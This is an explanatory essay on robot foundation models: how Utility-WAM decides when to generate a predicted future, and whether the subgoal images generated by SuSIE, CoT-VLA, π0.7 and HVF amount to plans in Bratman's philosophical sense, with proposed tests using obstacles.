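The term ⟨r, Δa⟩ is large when the future changes the action in the right direction, and ‖Δa‖² grows with the size of the change. Suppose the person moved the gripper 4 millimetres and the network without the future would move it 2, so *r* is 2. A change of +1 brings the action closer to the person's, so *u* is 3. A change of +5 goes in the right direction but overshoots, so *u* is −5. This measure also penalises valid movements that differ from the demonstration, such as grasping the can from the other side.

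Utility-WAM adds two small networks to the trained model. One, an adapter, corrects the action when the model uses a generated future. During the adapter's training, the model predicts each action three times: without a future, with a generated future, and with the real future from the recording. If the real future reduces the error by more than 5%, the adapter learns to change the action as the real future would. Otherwise it learns to stay close to the prediction made without a future. Training also penalizes the adapter whenever its corrected prediction is worse than the one made without a future.

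With the adapter, the loss on the stapler task shrank from 54 points to 6, and the loss on the can task from 34 to 14. The average on RoboTwin rose from 91.1% to 92.8%, and these two tasks account for 80% of that gain. Training the adapter only to imitate the demonstrations raised the average to 91.4%, so the penalty and the comparison with the real future contributed more than the extra parameters.

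The other network is a gate that decides whether to generate a future. It takes the current camera images, the instruction and the robot's joint positions, and estimates whether a corrected future would improve the action. If not, the model skips the video and predicts the action directly.

| Version | LIBERO success | LIBERO delay | RoboTwin success | RoboTwin delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never generates a future | 97.4% | 274 ms | 91.9% | 280 ms |
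| Always generates a future, no correction | 98.2% | 468 ms | 91.1% | 529 ms |
| Utility-WAM with adapter and gate | 98.9% | 436 ms | 93.3% | 328 ms |

On RoboTwin, Utility-WAM's gate skips 75.5% of the videos and reduces the delay by 38% compared with always generating one. On LIBERO, it skips only 13% and reduces the delay by 6.7%. Utility-WAM is still slower than never generating a video, by 17% on RoboTwin and 59% on LIBERO. A gate that chose at random reached at most 92.6% on RoboTwin, less than a percentage point below the learned gate.

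Zhang and colleagues also tested the system on a real two-armed robot, which had to place a cup, insert a can and stack three blocks. Utility-WAM succeeded in 53 of 60 attempts and Fast-WAM in 43. The shared network without a predicted future succeeded in 47, so part of the lead over Fast-WAM comes from differences in training. The remaining lead of six attempts could easily be due to chance.

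## Is the image a plan?

SuSIE, CoT-VLA and π0.7 share an author, Chelsea Finn, but describe the generated image differently. SuSIE (Black et al.) calls its image model a "high-level planner". CoT-VLA (Zhao et al.) says its image represents the robot's "planned state". π0.7 (Ai et al.) lists its images as part of the prompt, next to the text and the desired speed. The word "plan" suggests more than a picture of the next moment. It suggests, for example, that the system compared several grasps before choosing one, or that it will look for another grasp if this one fails.

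### What a plan requires

One could place five conditions on a plan:

1. It represents a future state.
2. The system produces it because of the task.
3. Its content guides the action.
4. The system chose it over alternatives in view of their consequences.
5. It persists while the robot acts, and the system revises it when something blocks it.

An image can affect a movement without guiding it. Philosophers call this problem causal deviance. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), someone intends to shake as a signal to a confederate, and the intention makes him so nervous that he shakes, but he does not shake intentionally. A garbled subgoal image that makes the arm hover is a similar case, because the image causes the movement but the arm does not do what the image shows.

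The condition about alternatives comes from work on planning as search. In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) describe AI planning methods as searching possible actions for a sequence that achieves a goal, and decision theory as weighing a given set of options. They argue that a rational agent needs both abilities. For a robot, this would mean considering several grasps, estimating the result of each, and picking the best.

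The persistence condition comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of intention (Bratman 1987). In this theory, a plan is a commitment that reduces how much an agent has to deliberate. In an example from the 1988 paper, an agent who has decided to attend a meeting no longer weighs every option. She works out how to get there on time and ignores options that would make her miss it. This only works if she doesn't keep reconsidering whether to go, but she also has to be able to give up the plan when circumstances change.

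How much change should prompt someone to reconsider a plan is left open. In a passage quoted in *Intention inertia and the plasticity of planning* (Makowski, 2016), Bratman imagines one person who reconsiders after a slight surprise and another who does so only after something like an earthquake. Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, also distinguishes reconsidering a plan from revising it. For example, someone who hears about a concert at home may reconsider a trip to New York and still go.

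Search and commitment can each occur without the other. A chess program that starts a new search before every move compares alternatives but need not stick to any line of play. A cook who makes the same soup every Friday may stick to a plan he never compared with another.

### Applying the conditions

| Condition | SuSIE | CoT-VLA | π0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Represents a future state | Yes | Yes | Yes |
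| Arises because of the task | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the current sub-step |
| Content guides the action | Yes, by design | Probably, to an unknown degree | Probably, on some tasks |
| System compares alternatives | No | No | No |
| Persists | For 20 steps | For 10 actions | Until the sub-step changes, or for 4 seconds |
| Changes when blocked | Only if the new photograph leads to a different image | Only if the new photograph leads to a different image | Also if the sub-step changes |

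All three systems draw a single image at random from the distribution they have learned, and use it without comparing it with alternatives. Their image generators also can't estimate the effects of a particular movement, because they don't take movements as input. Black and colleagues count this as an advantage because it lets them train SuSIE's image model separately from the controller. But it means the image model can depict the gripper at the tip of a carrot without being able to predict what would happen if the robot lifted the carrot from there.

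π0.7 has something that resembles a preference for good outcomes. Its image generator also receives labels describing the recording, including a quality score from 1 to 5 and whether the robot made a mistake. At run time, the software always asks for a quality of 5 and no mistakes, which should steer the generator towards images like those in good recordings. But the people who labelled the recordings made that comparison in advance, and the robot doesn't compare possible next steps. GHIL-Glue does compare candidate images, but its classifier estimates whether they show progress, not what would happen if the controller tried to reach them.

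Persistence is harder to judge. *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) defines an agent's commitment to a goal by the conditions under which the agent can drop it. SuSIE drops a subgoal only when 20 steps have passed. On Bratman's view, as summarised in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, an agent needs a special reason to give up a plan it has adopted, and the passing of 20 steps is not such a reason.

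SuSIE also generates each new image without access to the previous one, as does CoT-VLA, so neither model has a record of its earlier choice. If successive images show the same grasp, this is because the gripper is already close to that end of the carrot in the new photograph.

The images resemble plans in Bratman's account in one way. SuSIE keeps its images for a while to save computation, much as Bratman's agents keep their plans because thinking takes time. The reason is even stronger for π0.7, which takes over a second to generate a set of images. But these systems cannot keep a good image for longer or drop a bad one sooner based on how the attempt is going.

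In π0.7, the sequence of written sub-steps is closer to a plan in Bratman's sense than the images are. Ai and colleagues can use a person's coaching to train a language policy that chooses these sub-steps. The policy receives the overall task, the robot's observations and a record of the sub-steps it has already chosen. It can leave details such as the grasp for later. However, nothing in the paper suggests that it compares several possible sequences.

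### A search over subgoal images

*Hierarchical Foresight* (Nair and Finn, 2019) presents hierarchical visual foresight (HVF), a system that does choose between subgoal images. The user supplies a picture of the finished task, such as a desk with its sliding door closed and two blocks pushed off, and the system looks for intermediate images that divide the task into manageable parts.

HVF uses two networks, both trained on recordings of random robot movements. One turns a short list of random numbers into a picture of a state the scene could be in. The other predicts the video that would follow from a given sequence of actions. To estimate how hard it is to get from one picture to another, the program tries many action sequences in the video network, refines the most promising ones, and measures how far the predicted frames are from the target, pixel by pixel. Write C(s, s′) for this cost.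 With *s_0* for the current scene, *s_g* for the finished task and *K* subgoals in between, HVF looks for the images that solve:

minimise over s_1, ..., s_K: max{C(s_0, s_1), C(s_1, s_2), ..., C(s_K, s_g)}

The search runs as follows:

1. The program draws 200 random samples and turns each into a list of *K* subgoal images.
2. It estimates the cost of every segment, from the current scene through each subgoal to the finished task.
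3. It scores each list by its most expensive segment.
4. It keeps the 40 best lists, adjusts the random distribution to resemble them, and draws 200 new samples. It repeats this for at least five rounds.
5. The robot pursues the subgoals in the best list one after another. It moves on when it is close enough to a subgoal or runs out of time.

The program ranks subgoals by their highest-cost segment because the total cost may not favour a useful division. On a straight path of ten metres, a subgoal after one metre and a subgoal after five both give a total of ten, but only the second keeps both segments short. The choice made little difference in a simulated maze, where HVF with two subgoals succeeded in 54% of 100 trials when it minimised the highest segment cost and 53% when it minimised the average.

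The subgoals themselves helped much more. Without subgoals, the same planner succeeded in 33% of maze trials. Giving it five times as many action samples raised this only to 35%, so the gain from subgoals did not come merely from trying more movements. On the desk task with the door and two blocks, the success rate was about 15% with zero or one subgoal and over 42% with two.

Nair and Finn also compared HVF with time-agnostic prediction, an earlier method that predicts a likely frame between the start and the goal. On the desk tasks, this method's pictures were plausible but too close to the start or the goal to help, so a likely picture is not always useful. SuSIE, CoT-VLA and π0.7 can rely on likely pictures because they learn mostly from people who were trying to complete the task and whose next step was usually sensible. HVF's networks learned from random movements, which were not chosen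 to complete a task.

Searching for subgoals takes a lot of computation. Two subgoals divide the task into three segments, so HVF makes 600 estimates of how hard a segment is in each round, and at least 3,000 before the robot moves. Each estimate requires its own search over actions. Longer lists of subgoals are harder to search, and the method failed in the maze with five or more. Black and colleagues point out that SuSIE avoids searching for actions with a large video model, which takes a lot of computation, because a trained controller produces the actions directly. But in HVF, that search also produces the estimates used to compare subgoals.

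HVF meets the condition about alternatives but not the one about revision. It computes its subgoals once, at the start, and keeps them even if it fails to reach one. Nair and Finn note that it could in principle repeat the search at every step. They measured success rates only in simulation. On real robot data, they examined the generated images but did not have a robot act on them, so the results don't show that search would improve a modern system like π0.7.

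### Plan, instruction or forecast

The best argument for calling the image a plan is that, like a plan, it separates deciding what to do from working out the movements. Black and colleagues compare SuSIE to a person who makes a high-level plan and then leaves the movements to muscle memory. Bratman (2017) writes in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time* that plans settle practical issues, pose problems of means, filter solutions to those problems and guide action. A picture of the gripper at the tip of the carrot does something like all four. It settles which end to grasp, leaves the controller to work out how to get there, rules out movements to the other end, and guides the arm.

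Plans in Bratman's sense are also partial. A person can decide to buy a book before deciding how to pay for it. A subgoal image likewise leaves the arm's path open, but it has to show the end state in full detail, so it cannot represent "grasp the carrot at whichever end is free".

The image can also be read as a detailed instruction. This reading fits π0.7 best, because the policy receives the image together with the text and can work without the image. Ai and colleagues describe the images as a "hint for selecting better actions". A person could give the policy a photograph instead, just as they can give it a sentence. Someone who follows a detailed instruction has not made a plan by doing so, even if the person who wrote it has.

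In these systems, the robot's own software produces the instruction, so whether the image is an instruction or a plan depends partly on where one draws the boundary of the system. SuSIE's controller receives the image from outside, as an instruction. For SuSIE as a whole, whether the image is a plan depends on whether the process that produced it amounts to planning.

On a third reading, the image is a forecast of what the camera would show next if a demonstrator carried out the task, because that is what the generators learn to predict. SuSIE's image model is trained to give high probability to the frame that came later in the recording, and the training doesn't measure whether reaching that frame was a good way to complete the task. The action step then infers which movement leads from the current frame to the forecast one, which is an inverse dynamics problem, and neither step needs to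 represent why that movement is worth making.

The forecast reading also explains why badly timed labels cause errors in π0.7's image generator, and why SuSIE's image model depicts states that its own controller cannot reach. We would expect both faults in a model that predicts recordings of human operators.

But a subgoal image, unlike an ordinary forecast, helps to bring about what it shows. The Stanford Encyclopedia's article discusses a view on which an intention is a representation that guides and controls what it represents, and the image is similar in this respect. The folding test with the UR5e arms is also awkward for the view that the image is a forecast, because nobody had recorded a demonstration of folding on that robot. The model would have to be forecasting, by analogy with other robots, what a competent operator would do with this one.

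The generator produces the image as a forecast, and the controller uses it as an instruction. Together, these descriptions fit the systems better than "plan" does. Calling the image a plan would require evidence that the system chooses between possible futures or keeps to one for a reason, and the published designs contain no explicit mechanism for either.

### Four cases

The readings can also be tested against what happens when the picture and the action come apart.

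A robot may predict an image of its gripper around a carrot, then close the gripper beside it. Zhao and colleagues report failures of this kind for CoT-VLA and attribute them to action chunking, not to the images. Such failures are consistent with every reading of the image, since a robot can execute a good plan badly, follow a clear instruction clumsily, or infer the wrong movement from a correct forecast.

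A robot can correctly pick up a carrot even when the predicted picture shows its gripper holding a spoon. GR-MG's policy may have done something similar, since it succeeded far more often than an automated evaluator approved its pictures, although the evaluator may have been too strict. Such cases are a problem for the plan reading, because if the robot succeeds by doing something other than what the picture shows, the picture was not the plan it acted on. The other readings can easily explain the success, since the policy could have followed the written instruction or made little use of a bad forecast.

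On short new tasks, π0.7 did about as well without subgoal images as with them. The images were therefore unnecessary for success on these tasks, and the policy could organise its behaviour without them. But equal success rates don't show that the movements were the same, and even identical movements wouldn't prove that the policy ignored the images when it had them. It could have used them and still been able to produce the same movements without them.

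Ai and colleagues report a similar result. People steering a small two-armed robot to put a shirt into a bag used one arm to hold the bag open and the other to insert the shirt. π0.7 did the task with a single, larger UR5e arm by picking up the shirt and placing it in the bag. Ai and colleagues do not attribute this change of method to subgoal images. Adapting the method to a new robot looks like something a planner would do, but π0.7 may have done it here without any subgoal image.

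If a robot fully followed a different picture substituted for the generated one, that would establish that the picture guides the action. It would not make the picture a plan, because a network that only infers movements from pairs of frames would follow it too. The replacement tests so far suggest that the picture's content can matter, but none of them establishes how far a policy would follow the picture when it conflicts with the instruction.

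### Can imitation produce planning?

One objection is that no system trained by imitation can plan. The operators decided how to grasp the carrot, and the network learned which frames tend to follow which. On this view, the operators did the planning, and the image is only a trace of it.

The reply is that a picture's origin does not settle its function. People also learn to plan partly by copying others. Bratman and colleagues characterise plans by the roles they play in reasoning and action, and these roles don't depend on how an agent learned to plan. Cariani makes a related point about artificial agents. Philosophers disagree about whether intentions are just combinations of beliefs and desires, but he thinks this matters little for the design of an agent, provided intentions have a distinct role in it.

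HVF is a useful test of the objection. To avoid the computation that searching requires, Nair and Finn suggest training a network to produce subgoals directly. Suppose such a network learned to output the same images that the search would have found. It would not compare alternatives at run time, but its images would be just as good for the task, and it would be strange to call the search's images a plan but not the network's identical ones. The two methods would differ in unfamiliar situations, where a search can evaluate a new obstacle if the video network predicts its effects, while the trained network may repeat what used to work.

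The objection therefore fails as a general argument, but the reply shows only that imitation could produce planning. Training on recorded frames favours internal comparison of possible futures only where it improves the network's predictions, and in familiar scenes the network can predict well by reproducing common patterns. π0.7's results on unfamiliar tasks are the best evidence that its images involve more than reproducing such patterns. However, Ai and colleagues acknowledge that their dataset is so large and varied that they often cannot tell which tasks are new to the model.

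### Does "chain of thought" fit a single image?

Zhao and colleagues borrowed the term "chain of thought" from language models. It fits CoT-VLA in one respect, because the network generates a subgoal image before the action and then uses that image as an input for the action.

The word "chain" fits less well. In a written chain of thought, each step can build on the steps before it. CoT-VLA generates one image, acts, and then generates the next image from a new photograph, not from the previous generated image. Within an image, later patches depend on earlier ones, but the 256 patches are parts of one picture, not successive steps towards a conclusion. CoTDiffusion comes closer to a chain because it generates each keyframe from the one before.

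The word "thought" raises a different problem. A written chain of thought can include an option and the reason for rejecting it, for example that the thick end of the carrot is blocked and the tip is free. It can also include conditions, such as what to do if the carrot slips. A single picture can show the gripper at the tip, but not that the thick end was considered or why it was rejected. Zhao and colleagues write that the subgoal images capture the state of the model's reasoning process. An image shows at most the outcome of that process, and only if the image and the action depend on the same computation. "Visual subgoal" describes what CoT-VLA generates without these implications.

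### Blocking the depicted route

An experiment could test for planning by blocking the route shown in the predicted image and checking whether the next image changes. Suppose the robot can grasp a carrot at either end, and its image generator usually shows the gripper approaching the thick end. The experimenter places a heavy jar against that end, so that the gripper can only reach the tip, and generates 50 images, because generation is random and a single changed image would prove little. For comparison, the experimenter generates 50 images without the jar and another 50 with the jar elsewhere on the table, where it blocks nothing.

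If the images switch to the tip only when the jar is in the way, the generator is sensitive to what is possible in the scene. If they still show the gripper at the thick end, or even passing through the jar, it is probably reproducing a common pattern. Images that switch could still be forecasts, because people in the recordings may often have reached around jars. The experimenter should use obstacles that are absent from the training data, and also vary the consequences of each grasp. For instance, the gripper could be able to reach both ends of the carrot, but a shelf above the plate could prevent it from putting the carrot down if it holds the thick end. A system that chooses grasps by their consequences should then prefer the tip, even though nothing blocks the thick end.

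A separate test would show how the controller uses the subgoal image. The experimenter places the jar against the carrot's thick end but keeps the old subgoal image. If the arm pushes against the jar, the controller is treating the subgoal image as a fixed target. If the arm takes the carrot by the tip, the controller is using the subgoal image as a hint and relying on the camera image for the rest.

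The obstacle can also be invisible. Suppose someone has glued the thick end to the table, so the gripper closes on it, fails to lift it and lets go. If the gripper returns to its starting position, the new photograph looks like the old one. SuSIE and CoT-VLA generate the next image from only the photograph and the instruction, so they are just as likely as before to show the grasp that just failed. π0.7's policy can receive past frames, but its image generator does not, so the failure can change the generated image only if the language policy or a human coach changes the sub-step.

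A new image may repeat the earlier grasp simply because the gripper has moved closer to it, so persistence needs a separate test. After the generator has shown a grasp at the tip and the arm has started towards it, the experimenter could return the arm to its starting position and request a new image. A system that retains its earlier choice should show a grasp at the tip again, unless there is a reason to change. SuSIE and CoT-VLA would instead sample a new image at random.
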